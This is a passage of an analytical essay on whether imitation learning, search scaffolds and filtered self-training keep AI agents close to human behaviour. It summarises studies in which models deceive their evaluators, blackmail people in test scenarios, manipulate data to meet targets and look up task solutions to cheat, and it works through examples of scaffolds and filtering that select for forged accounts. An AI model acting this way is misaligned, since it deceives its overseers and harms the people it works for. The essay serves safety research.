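In best-of-n sampling, the scaffold samples n complete plans from the imitator, scores them with a separate program and carries out the one with the highest score. If the imitator produces a certain kind of plan with probability q, the chance that at least one of n samples is of that kind is at most nq. The scaffold can only pick from these samples, so the chance that it picks a plan of that kind is also at most nq.

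Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the KL divergence of this procedure from the original model is at most

ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which is about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Earlier papers had used the formula as if it were exact, but it can be much too high. If a model has only two possible answers, both equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however many samples the scaffold takes.

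As with quantilizers, the limit on the ratio protects better against rare disasters than the limit in nats. Choosing the best of 1,000 plans can raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to at most one in a million, so a single round of best-of-n changes an imitator fairly mildly.

However, scaffolds often search at every step. Beirami and colleagues also analyse a version that picks the best of n continuations for each block of text before generating the next, which they describe as a simple form of tree search. Their limit on the KL divergence grows in proportion to the number of blocks. The limit on the ratio is n^T after T choices, so it grows exponentially, as it does when a quantilizer ranks single decisions.

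Suppose a fraud takes 20 steps, and at each step the imitator has a one in ten chance of suggesting the next part of it. Without the scaffold, the imitator would complete the fraud once in 10²⁰ runs. Now suppose the scaffold samples 30 suggestions at every step, and the scorer always ranks a fraudulent one highest. The fraud then continues at each step with a probability of about 96 per cent, and the agent completes it in 42 per cent of runs, using only 600 samples per run. If the scaffold instead sampled 600 complete plans and chose the best, the probability of completing the fraud would stay below 1 in 10¹⁷.

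With that much search, the imitator supplies the options and the scorer largely determines which one the system takes, so the scorer acts as the system's objective. If the scorer estimates how much cash the company will have on 31 December, the system selects plans by how well they serve a distant goal and so fits the definition of a long-term planning agent, even though nobody trained the model on a reward. If the scorer instead estimates how likely the clerk would have been to take each step, more search makes the system act more like a typical clerk.

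Rules based on training can also fail to cover this kind of planning ability. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) stresses that much of current agents' reasoning ability comes from computation at the time of use, including tree search. Several companies may also run the same randomized search without knowing about one another. As more companies do this, it becomes more likely that one finds the best solution, but also that one finds a loophole that breaks an important constraint.

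### Composition

Osogami accepts that developers can identify and exclude actions that are harmful by themselves, and that combinations of a few actions may also carry little risk. But he is concerned about sequences of thousands or millions of optimized actions, since nobody can be confident that such a sequence is safe just because each action in it is.

Even a short sequence of model calls can cause trouble without any search. Suppose one call imitates a purchasing officer who splits a $9,000 bill into two equal parts to fit the monthly budget, and another imitates a manager who approves anything under $5,000 without looking at it. Plenty of people would do one or the other, but together the two calls result in a $9,000 payment that nobody examined.

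This couldn't happen so easily if every call received the complete record and accurately predicted what the same person would do next. Multiplying the predicted probabilities of each step would then give the probability of that person carrying out the whole plan, so a plan they would almost never carry out would remain very unlikely. Scaffolds often break this condition by giving each call only part of the task, or by having different calls imitate different people. A company can similarly do things that none of its employees would have chosen. But an employee who sees something odd can ask a colleague about it, whereas a call that receives only part of the task may have no way to find out about the rest.

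### The case for language agents

Some researchers nevertheless regard scaffolding as one of the safer ways to get a capable agent. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that language agents, which store their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary text, make a catastrophic loss of control less likely. A developer can state the goal in a sentence instead of turning it into a reward, and can read the agent's plans. Seth Herd, who writes about alignment, considers it markedly safer to give natural-language goals to a system that mostly thinks in natural language than to use any RL proposal he has come across.

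In an online exchange, two researchers agreed that written reasoning and decomposition (splitting a task into smaller ones) looked like the most plausible way to turn systems less capable than people into trusted systems more capable than people. One of them concluded that keeping these methods as the main source of superhuman ability would be safer than using long-horizon RL, which encourages a capable agent to interfere with its feedback. On this view, a long series of steps could achieve more than the clerk ever did, even though each step is one the clerk might have written.

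The other researcher doubted that avoiding RL would be enough. A system can still hack a reward by planning against a learned model of what scores well, or by predicting which actions lead to a high reward. They preferred that an overseer judge each action on its merits, so that the score doesn't depend on what happens when the agent carries it out. A scaffold could use these scores in its search, which would keep the horizon short. The first researcher largely agreed but wanted a stricter definition of carrying out an action. If the overseer discusses a proposed action with many people and AI assistants before scoring it, that discussion is already a consequence of the proposal, and an agent might gain by influencing it.

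Written plans also help only if somebody reads them. At 200 words per step, 100,000 steps produce 20 million words, which would take a person about 1,300 hours to read. An AI monitor could read them faster, but the safety case would then depend on the monitor as well. The text may leave out some of the planning, as it did with the small model that Nainani and colleagues studied.

Supporters could answer that a call with little input and little output has less room for hidden planning. That seems right, but limiting each call's input also allowed the $9,000 bill to go through. A developer who relies on decomposition therefore needs some check on the assembled plan, by a person or system that understands all of it.

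### Base models in agent loops

Few experiments have used a pure imitator as an agent. *APTBench* (2025) explains that existing agent tests are mainly for models trained to follow instructions, and that base models struggle with complex instructions and long exchanges. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) describes the available tests as "either too agentic to run or not agentic enough" to predict a base model's performance after further training.

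Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, got round this by treating a run as a document for the base model to continue. The document opens with the task and three steps taken by an instruction-tuned model. The base model then writes a thought and a command, and the scaffold executes the command and adds the result to the document. This repeats for up to 30 steps. If the model submits without editing anything, or keeps repeating an action, the scaffold gives it one hint. If it does the same thing again, the run ends.

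The researchers tested six base models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, with eight runs per task. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded in 21.85 per cent of runs with the scaffold SWE-agent and 32.95 per cent with another scaffold, OpenHands. Switching from SWE-agent to OpenHands lowered an older Qwen model's success rate from 7.38 to 4.00 per cent, and barely changed that of the base version of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, from 37.70 to 37.52 per cent. The format of the document also had a large effect. On 100 of the tasks, one model's success rate was about 4 per cent when the whole run was in JSON, a rigid data format, and 33 per cent when it was in a mixture of Markdown and XML.

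Scaffolding can thus get fairly competent work out of a model that has had no separate RL stage. But the base models were poor at carrying tasks through to completion. After a failed test, the larger Qwen3.5 base model made a valid new edit 32 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for its post-trained version. MiMo's base model explicitly submitted its work in 27 per cent of runs, and its post-trained version in 89 per cent. These comparisons are rough because the post-trained models ran in an ordinary scaffold. On the sample of 100 tasks, repetition still ended 3 per cent of the Qwen model's runs and 8 per cent of MiMo's. This may be a simple form of drift, since a command is more likely to appear a third time in a document that already contains it twice.

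Qin and colleagues also checked whether the agent cheated by searching the internet for existing solutions. It tried to reach the internet in 144 of 24,000 runs, and in 17 of those it seemed to be looking for a solution to the task. That is about one run in 1,400, so a company that ran thousands of such tasks should still expect a few attempts. The researchers didn't check for other kinds of cheating, and runs of only 30 steps leave little time for drift to develop.

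These models may also have learned to act as agents during pre-training. When Qin and colleagues trained a base model, its success rate rose from 10.15 to 27.30 per cent during the stage that introduced records resembling agents' runs. That stage also introduced longer documents, so either change could have contributed. A model that has learned to imitate agents is still an imitator, but its abilities as an agent don't come from the scaffold alone.

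*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) reports that pretrained models already deceived their evaluators in two of three agent tasks, and that RL for task success then raised the deception rate to nearly 100 per cent in all three. The paper's explanation is that human raters rarely inspect an agent's entire history, so an action they don't see can earn reward if it makes success more likely. The initial deception is hard to attribute to imitation, because "pretrained" can also describe a model that has had some instruction tuning or RL, but the later increase came from RL and not from the scaffold.

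### Changing the scaffold around a fixed model

More experiments keep a finished model's weights fixed and vary what surrounds it. The largest, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), compared six leading models with and without three scaffolds, using 60,112 scored answers. The tests covered social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. A scaffold that alternates reasoning with actions and one that uses several agents each lowered the combined safety score by only 0.8 percentage points. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends them to separate model calls and merges the answers. It lowered the score by 7.3 points.

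Map-reduce is a real example of calls receiving too little information. Gringras examined 150 inputs to the splitting step and found multiple-choice options in 75 of them, but at any position among the separate calls, at most five inputs included the options. Most calls therefore answered an open question, and a final call had to match their answers to options those calls had not received. This also makes the 7.3 points hard to interpret, because Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open questions, along with the scoring each requires, could change the measured score by 5 to 20 points even without a scaffold.

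The average also combines opposite effects on different models. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A developer therefore can't assume that a scaffold harmless with one model will be harmless with another. The experiment tested answers to questions, not long runs of actions, so it provides little evidence about drift or search for a distant goal.

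Other researchers have changed only the instructions that a scaffold gives the model. They often start from the blackmail scenario in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, in which the models had only harmless business goals. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* repeats the scenario with seven smaller models. Adding three permissive lines to the instructions, including one that allowed the use of personal information to achieve the goal, raised the blackmail rate of Ministral 8B from 18 to 68 per cent and that of Gemma 3 12B from 28 to 61 per cent. Such lines may lead a predictor to continue the text as a kind of story in which blackmail is likely.

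The way a scaffold's instructions state the goal and the agent's role can also change behaviour greatly, without any training. In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026), agents misbehaved in 70.3 per cent of cases when the goal was explicit and in 44.2 per cent when it was only implied. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares two nearly identical jobs in which an agent had to check experimental data against statistical thresholds and write a report. Models preparing a journal submission misbehaved in 66.7 per cent of runs, often by manipulating the data, but the same models misbehaved in only 4.5 per cent of runs when preparing a grant renewal. The size of the gap between the two jobs is hard to explain by the pursuit of a good result alone, because both gave the agent a similar target. It fits more easily with a model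 that plays different characters in different settings.

All of these models had been through post-training, so the experiments can't show how a pure imitator would respond. The best-known scenarios are also becoming less useful as tests. *From 8B to Frontier* reports that recent OpenAI and Anthropic models misbehaved in at most 1 per cent of runs under every set of instructions, while DeepSeek V3.2 committed blackmail in 94 per cent. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) was meant to test whether a different reasoning scaffold would reduce harmful actions in two such scenarios, but the models took no harmful actions with the ordinary scaffold, so there was nothing to reduce. The paper calls for harder and less public scenarios.

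To isolate the effect of scaffolding on an imitator, researchers would need a model trained to act as an agent by imitation alone. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) trains Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to imitate recorded sequences of tool calls that contain no written reasoning. This method could help, but that model had already been through post-training. Researchers could instead apply the method to a base model, then vary the number of steps, the amount of search and the scorer's horizon one at a time to see which makes the agent's behaviour least like that of the people it learned from.

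## Imitating superhuman or machine-made demonstrations

The guarantees for imitators don't depend on the demonstrator being human. Pinsker's inequality limits the gap between an imitator and whatever produced its recordings, even if that was a chess engine. The safety argument therefore needs a separate premise, that humans have never done certain terrible things and rarely try. Developers can no longer rely on that premise when they train a model on a planner's output or on the best of the model's own attempts. Even with purely human recordings, an imitator can outperform everyone it learned from.

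### Outplaying the players in the data

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small language models on chess games from Lichess. Three models learned only from players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500 respectively. The models read each game as a string of characters, without seeing the board or being given the rules or the players' ratings. Each then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three levels of strength. The models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500, well above anyone in their data. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did no better than the best players in its data.

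The gain came from the temperature, a setting that controls how a model chooses from its own predictions. At a temperature of 1, it draws each move with the probability it predicts. Near zero, it almost always plays the move it considers most likely. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, an imitator can't beat its best teacher at a temperature of 1. A perfect imitator of k players who contribute equally to the data plays the average of their policies, so its expected reward is the average of theirs,

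R(imitator) = (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_k) / k,

and an average can't exceed the largest of its terms.

At a temperature near zero, a model picks the most likely answer, which works like a majority vote over its demonstrations instead of an average of them. Suppose a clerk has a 60 per cent chance of giving each bill the right account code, and otherwise picks one of four wrong codes at random. A model that copies the clerk faithfully is also right 60 per cent of the time. A model that always picks the clerk's most likely code is right every time, even though it learned from no one better, because each wrong code has only a 10 per cent chance.

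Majority voting works only if the errors vary. If 60 out of 100 clerks apply the same outdated tax rule, the majority answer will follow that rule on every bill. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a lack of variety also limited the model trained on games by players rated up to 1,500. In common positions, the stronger players' choices differed less. A player rated 1,000 may resemble a 1,500 player who makes random mistakes, but the same doesn't seem to be true of a 1,500 player compared with a 2,000 player.

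The majority vote doesn't give the model a new aim. Its training objective doesn't reward winning, and if the players had all been trying to lose, the vote would have made it better at losing. Zhang and colleagues say that they found only that errors were removed, with no sign of solutions that a human expert couldn't devise. The vote can even make an imitator safer, since it filters out a fraud that one clerk in a hundred would commit, but if most clerks would commit the fraud, the imitator will commit it every time.

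Always choosing the most common human move can also produce a long sequence very unlike any human's, even though each move is ordinary. Suppose the most common move has a 40 per cent chance at each of 38 turns. A player who drew moves with those probabilities would choose the most common one every time in about one game in 10¹⁵.

### Combining what different people know

Averaging is only one way to surpass a group of teachers. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also studies a model that learns whose answers to follow on each subject. Suppose an accountant answers 90 per cent of tax questions correctly and 40 per cent of legal ones, and a lawyer does the reverse. On an even mixture of questions, each scores 65 per cent. If both write equally often about both subjects, a model that imitates them at a temperature of 1 also scores 65 per cent. But if each writes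 90 per cent of the text on their own subject, the model scores 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 40, or 85 per cent. The improvement therefore depends on data in which people write more about the subjects they know well.

To test this, Abreu and colleagues invented a world of people and places and trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, on paragraphs written by simulated experts. When 100 experts each knew 20 per cent of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, the model answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly. When there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew, the model came close to a perfect score, even though each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts.

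Getting a model to combine facts from different experts was harder. If one expert knows which firm owns a ship and another knows who runs the firm, neither can say who runs the firm that owns the ship. A larger, billion-parameter model answered 34 per cent of such questions correctly, against 20 per cent for a simple shortcut. It answered more than 60 per cent correctly when it could write down the intermediate step. Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

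These results undermine the claim that an imitator can't be more capable than its demonstrators. A model that combined a forger's knowledge of documents with a banker's knowledge of how banks check payments might manage a fraud that neither could commit alone. But combining their knowledge wouldn't give the model a reason to commit fraud. That would have to come from dishonest people in the training data, a user's request, or later training.

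### A chess engine as the demonstrator

The human limit on aims is harder to defend when a planner makes the demonstrations. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) gave an early large-scale example in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, first known as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days. They then trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict the estimates.

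The network evaluates each legal move once, without searching through future positions, and the program plays the move with the best predicted result. Against people on Lichess it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs it reached 2,299, compared with 2,713 for Stockfish under the time limit used to generate the data. The human games supplied only the positions, so the players' ability didn't limit the network's. Stockfish's ability probably did, and Ruoss and colleagues think a network trained this way is unlikely to do much better than the engine it learns from.

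Ruoss and colleagues also trained small networks to predict Stockfish's chosen move directly, which is behaviour cloning. These networks solved 65.7 per cent of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 83.3 per cent for networks of the same size that predicted the value of every move. Much of the difference came from the amount of training data, since each position provides only one best move but about 30 move values.

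How the two kinds of network choose moves matters more for the boundary than their scores. The behaviour cloner plays the move it predicts Stockfish would play. The stronger program estimates how each move will affect the outcome of the game and picks the best one. Within the game, it selects moves the way a long-term planning agent, by definition, selects plans, even though it was trained by ordinary supervised prediction, without reward. It works like the office scaffold whose scorer estimates year-end cash.

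### Copying a planner's answers or its planning

In an online discussion about avoiding RL, one commenter noted that a developer could train a policy by RL and then train another model to imitate it. As far as recorded behaviour goes, the imitator would be no safer than the original. If the RL agent forges an invoice in 5 per cent of its runs, so does a perfect imitator. The theorems that keep an imitator close to its demonstrator apply equally whether the demonstrator is a good clerk or a bad planner.

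The imitator may have advantages in practice. It learns from a fixed set of recordings, so its training can't reward a loophole that the RL agent never found. Developers can also inspect the recordings before training. If reviewers find and delete nine-tenths of the runs with forged invoices, about 0.5 per cent of the remaining runs contain one. A faithful imitator will forge invoices at about that rate, but the forgeries left in its training data are the ones reviewers found hardest to detect.

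An imitator's behavior in unfamiliar situations depends on what it has copied from the planner. If it has learned only the planner's answers, as a student might memorize good opening moves without understanding them, it would probably become less competent in situations the recordings don't cover, and less able to pursue the planner's goal. If it has learned to plan as the planner does, it could still pursue that goal in those situations.

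Chess networks show that a neural network can plan within a single evaluation, without a search program around it. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that chooses moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. They selected 22,500 difficult puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker version didn't. A simple classifier could use Leela's internal activity to identify the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy.

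They also tested whether Leela used this information. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position that affected the right answer, then copied the resulting activity, one square at a time, into Leela's evaluation of the original position. Copying the activity for the square where the later move would land reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to lower a 50 per cent probability to 13 per cent. Copying it for most other squares had far less effect. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network could process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider alternative lines, though this varied greatly between positions.

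Leela learned by RL, so these experiments don't show that an imitator of a planner learns to plan. Results from Ruoss and colleagues weakly suggest that it might. With the number of parameters held constant, networks with 16 layers solved more puzzles than those with two or four, possibly because the deeper networks calculate step by step from layer to layer. Depth could also help for other reasons. Even if a network plans, it doesn't necessarily act on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, a 2025 paper on the same kind of network, argues that learned habits can override the result of look-ahead.

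The student of Stockfish also had a weakness that suggests it hadn't learned the engine's plans. When a position offered several ways to win, it gave them all nearly the same value and, with no record of its earlier moves, could switch from one to another at each turn. It sometimes drew or even lost games it had practically won, so Ruoss and colleagues had to let Stockfish choose the move in such positions. A planner's values alone therefore don't always teach a student to stick to a plan.

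Language models are less likely to have this weakness, because they can read what they have already written. Developers also train them on a planner's written reasoning, not just its answers. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) cites a project in which Niklas Muennighoff and others trained a 32-billion-parameter model on reasoning by a more capable model from Google's Gemini family. The chess data never included Stockfish's search, but written reasoning can include attempts, doubts and changes of course. To imitate it well, the student has to write out similar steps, so it learns to copy some of the planning too.

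In the curriculum experiment by Cai and colleagues, a teacher's worked solutions helped other models solve harder problems, which suggests that students can learn methods from such solutions. The experiment didn't test whether the students also acquired the teacher's aims. If the teacher's reasoning includes "the tests only check the total, so I can enter it directly", a student could learn to treat this as normal. Reviewers could delete the sentence if they noticed it, but the teacher might also cheat without mentioning it.

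### Keeping only the attempts that worked

A model can also learn from its own demonstrations. A developer has it attempt many tasks, deletes the failed attempts and trains it to imitate the rest. The training step is ordinary imitation and uses no computed reward.

Suppose the office imitator usually reconciles the accounts by checking every entry or making a quick guess, but forges an entry once in a hundred attempts. The company keeps the attempts that leave the accounts balanced, retrains the model on them and repeats the process with new attempts. If each round of imitation is perfect, each method's share of attempts changes as follows.

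| Method | Chance that the accounts balance | Share at the start | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful check | 60% | 50% | 73.5% | 79.3% | 23.2% |
| Quick guess | 20% | 49% | 24.0% | 0.3% | under 0.01% |
| Forged entry | 100% | 1% | 2.5% | 20.4% | 76.8% |

In the early rounds, the model replaces guessing with careful work, and the results look like a clear success. By the tenth round, the accounts balance in 91 per cent of attempts, up from 41 per cent, mainly because the model now forges entries.

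Each round multiplies a method's share by its chance of success, s, and then rescales the shares so that they add up to one. After n rounds,

π_n(method) = π₀(method) · sⁿ / Z.

This equals the best policy under RL with a KL penalty, π₀ · exp(r/β) / Z, if the reward r is ln s and the penalty weight β is 1/n. More rounds of filtering therefore have the same effect as a weaker penalty.

Corrêa and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for individual training steps. They consider REINFORCE, a simple form of RL in which the reward R only scales each attempt's update, R · ∇ ln π(y). If the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, failures contribute nothing to the update. The average update over all attempts is therefore the update for imitating the successes, multiplied by the fraction of attempts that succeeded. With 41 successes in 100 attempts, the RL step points in the same direction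 as the imitation step and is 0.41 times as long. This holds when the current model made the attempts, but attempts by earlier versions need different weights.

Qin and Springenberg (2025) claim more broadly, in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, that imitating successful recordings, including those from other sources, maximizes a lower bound on the RL objective. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) sets out the proof. Let u be the probability of a recorded run under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the recordings. The RL objective gives a successful run a credit of u, and imitation gives it 1 + ln u, which equals u when u is 1 and is smaller otherwise. If the new policy makes the run ten times as likely, RL gives a credit of 10 and imitation gives 3.3.

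Filtered imitation is thus a more cautious form of RL, at least for a single batch of data. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that training without failures encourages the policy to stay near its data, which limits progress until the developer collects new attempts. In the office example, the company collects new attempts every round, so forgery can keep spreading. Qin and Springenberg instead make imitation more like RL by giving extra weight to preferred runs. One of their models solved 66.7 per cent of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition.

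The equivalence can prove too much. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) and *GFT* (2026) show that even copying an expert's answers can be written as RL. The model gets a reward of 1 for reproducing the recorded answer y* exactly, with a weight of 1/π(y*) to make up for how rarely it does so. The average update is then

π(y*) · [1/π(y*)] · ∇ ln π(y*) = ∇ ln π(y*),

which is the ordinary imitation update. *On the Generalization of SFT* presents this only as a theoretical way of looking at the method. It would be absurd to call a faithful copy of the clerk a dangerous RL agent on these grounds.

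Safety depends on how an attempt earns the 1. In plain imitation it must match what the clerk did, while in the filtered version it must make the accounts balance, whether or not any clerk would have worked that way. The filter also has a horizon. If the company keeps only the runs that end the year with the most cash, it selects for consequences up to a year away, even though each training step only teaches the model to predict the next action. A rule that restricted long-horizon RL by name would not cover this kind of filtering.

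### When users do the selecting

This can happen without anyone intending it. People who use a language model publish the answers they like, and developers collect text from the web to train later models, so the users' choices act as an implicit reward. Corrêa and colleagues point out that the web data for GPT-3.5 included text that users had produced with GPT-3 and chosen to share.

Corrêa and colleagues simulated this process with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 tasks from each of three kinds of planning puzzle. A program checked every plan, and the researchers retrained the model on the shortest valid plan for each task. After five rounds, the number of solved tasks had roughly tripled in two of the puzzles and increased fivefold in the third. On a puzzle about stacking blocks, the original model mostly found plans of up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many of up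 to 35. Filtering was responsible for most of the improvement. The average number of solved block puzzles rose from 52 to 154 with filtering but only to 79 without it, even though the unfiltered version trained on about 11 times as many examples in the last round.

The researchers tested the model on the same tasks for which it had collected solutions, so part of the gain may not carry over to new ones. Real users are also much less consistent than a program that checks plans. They might share an answer because it is correct, funny or flattering. Corrêa and colleagues worry that such hidden preferences could work against a developer's safety training, and that a biased filter could have a larger effect with each generation. They didn't measure how much of the web's text comes from models or what users actually select for. Still, their result makes it doubtful that a model trained on recent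 web text imitates only people, even if its developers never apply RL.

Leaving machine-made text unfiltered causes a different problem, called model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on their own output gradually lose its rarer forms. Suppose one run in 1,000 contains an unusual but sensible precaution, such as a clerk phoning a supplier whose bank details have changed. A sample of 1,000 runs has a 37 per cent chance of containing no example of it. A model trained only on such a sample might never take the precaution, and the next model, trained on its runs, would then have no examples to learn from. Corrêa and colleagues saw no clear sign of collapse in up to ten generations with filtering, but they don't know whether filtering prevents it or only delays it.

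### Traits that reviewers can't find in the data

Reviewers can delete visibly bad data, such as a forged invoice, but a student model might also pick up its teacher's traits from data in which nothing looks wrong. Cloud and others reported such an effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but correctly formatted numbers, then train a student on the rest without the instruction. When they ask the student about its favourite animal, it sometimes answers with enthusiasm for cats.

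One proposed explanation is that some outputs are entangled inside a network, so that making a certain number more likely also makes an unrelated word more likely. If so, the student would need much the same entanglements as the teacher to acquire the trait, as it would have if both started from the same model. A student that started from a different model should be much less likely to acquire it.

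Nief and colleagues found that the effect is real but fragile. They worked mainly with a Qwen model and 10,000 number sequences per dataset. The model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers about favourite animals without this training, and in up to 50.4 per cent after training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves. The increase depended on LoRA, a common method that uses less computation because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest when the addition had an intermediate capacity, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. The figure also fell to about 13 per cent when they removed the standard opening instruction, which identifies the model as Qwen.

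This makes subliminal learning an unreliable way for a trait to spread, but not a negligible one. When a different opening instruction was used in both training and testing, the wolf figure reached 97.9 per cent. Cloud and others had also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, where Nief and colleagues couldn't check their explanation because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service. But Nief and colleagues tested only simple preferences, such as favourite animals, trees and bands. A willingness to deceive auditors may be harder to pass on through a list of numbers.

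A student can also inherit a teacher's ordinary mistakes, even if the teacher was trained to imitate people. Suppose the probability of any event differs by at most 10 percentage points between the clerk and a first imitator, and by at most 10 between that imitator and a second one trained on its output. The second imitator can then differ from the clerk by up to 20 points. After ten such generations the limit is 100 points, which rules nothing out, even though each model copied the previous one fairly well.

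### What limits an imitator of any source

An imitator is limited by whatever produced and selected its data. Let M be the mixture of people and programs that produced the original recordings, and S the fraction of recordings that survived selection. As with a quantilizer, selection can make an event at most 1/S times as common. If K is the KL divergence between the selected data and the imitator, Pinsker's inequality gives

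P_imitator(A) ≤ P_M(A)/S + √(K/2).

Suppose human clerks forge an entry in one run out of 1,000, the company keeps 40 per cent of the runs, and K is 0.0002. The imitator then forges an entry in at most 1.25 per cent of its runs. If the company keeps only the best of every 1,000 runs, the formula gives no guarantee, because every run it keeps could contain a forgery, even though people made all the recordings.

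If an RL agent made the recordings, P_M(A) depends on what that agent does, and it no longer matters that no clerk has ever done A. The formula also assumes that the imitator samples actions with the probabilities it predicts. A developer who lowers the temperature, or has a scaffold pick the best of many plans, adds another round of selection after training.

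## What the boundary costs and whether rules can use it

To get the full protection of imitation, a company would have to record people, keep nearly all the recordings and add no reward afterwards. Its agent would then do the clerk's job much as the clerk did it when the recordings ended, although the clerk would have kept learning. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, and notes that most current AI systems lack it. If someone explains a tax dispute to a language model on Monday, the model won't remember it on Tuesday unless its scaffolding saved a note.

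Byrnes thinks that pure imitation can't supply this ability, and that any method that does will weaken the argument that imitators are safe. If he is right, companies will have a strong reason to cross the boundary, and a rule based on it would have to stop them.

### Why a frozen imitator stops improving

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (March 2026), Byrnes imagines a program that learns the Atari game *Breakout* by RL. It starts with random play and steadily improves by changing its weights. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, learns to predict every move in this history. The developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play on alone. Byrnes is confident that the transformer, unlike the RL program, would not keep improving for another ten million moves until it used strategies that the program had never shown it.

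Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator could continue the teacher's progress. If it considered every computable model, the teacher's learning algorithm would be among them, and it would eventually settle on that algorithm. A transformer can only settle on something that a network with fixed weights can compute. To continue the teacher's progress, it would have to compute in its activations what millions of changes to another network's weights would do. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out is to run the learning algorithm and change the weights, but a developer who does that is no longer training by imitation.

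One commenter estimated the limit from the number of layers in a transformer. Each learning step depends on the one before, and the input passes through a fixed number of layers, so the model can carry out only about as many steps as it has layers before its next output. For a network with 100 layers, that is about 100 steps.

Byrnes applies the same reasoning to people. He thinks a language model can imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying introductory category theory, which plenty of existing text explains. But he thinks it can't imitate the process by which Joe changes over that month, at least not well enough to follow him through years of building a field that doesn't exist yet. This is also a failure of imitation, because if the clerk learns to spot a new kind of forged invoice in the third year and the imitator doesn't, the KL divergence between them grows from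 then on.

### Notes as a substitute for learning

Several commenters replied that a model can write notes to itself and read them later. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which developers remove all linear algebra from a model's training data, then give the trained model a shelf of linear algebra textbooks to read as it works. He predicted that it would fail at any problem that goes beyond the books, because each concept depends on others and the model would have to make sense of them all afresh every time it produced a token. It would understand its own notes no better than the textbooks. A human student would also start out baffled, but her brain would change as she read.

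A commenter objected that writing removes the limit on the number of steps, because each token carries the result of the last layer back to the first. With practice, a model might learn to write explanations that suit it particularly well. The commenter also doubted that automating AI research would require learning as deep as a new branch of mathematics requires.

Notes can't replace weight changes in general, because they would have to be too long. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. A network with a million 16-bit weights holds 16 million bits, so writing out its weights once would take nearly a million tokens. But notes can be very short when only a few conclusions matter, which seems likely for an office job and less likely for a new science, though nobody has run the linear algebra experiment.

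Other researchers have trained transformers on the learning histories of RL agents and reported that the transformers learned how to learn. Byrnes doubts these reports. Someone who watches a friend spend an hour discovering a monster's weak point can then beat the monster in five minutes without having learned anything about learning. A fair test would cut off the histories while the RL agent was still improving and check whether the transformer overtook it. One commenter thought a published graph showed this, but later agreed that it didn't. Another reported a small success with a different type of network that carries an internal state from one step to the next. It imitated a simple rule for choosing among slot machines over 50 steps, and went on learning correctly up to step 100.

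Commenters also pointed out that the limit comes from the frozen transformer, whatever its training method. Byrnes largely agrees, since he makes the same claim about models trained by RL with verifiable rewards. A pure imitator is therefore at little disadvantage here compared with a frozen RL agent, though it would be at a large disadvantage compared with a system that kept updating its weights as it worked.

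### Byrnes and Wyeth on learning as people learn

Wyeth's route to alignment depends on copying a person closely. In an online exchange with him, Byrnes objected that a model trained purely to imitate someone lacks that person's ability to keep learning, and he thought the loss of capability would ruin the plan. Wyeth could add another method of continual learning, but the agent would then be only partly a product of imitation, and its later learning might change its aims. Byrnes gave the example of a program that learns *Pac-Man* from players who are kind to the ghosts. If it keeps learning by RL with the score as its reward, it will soon stop being kind to them.

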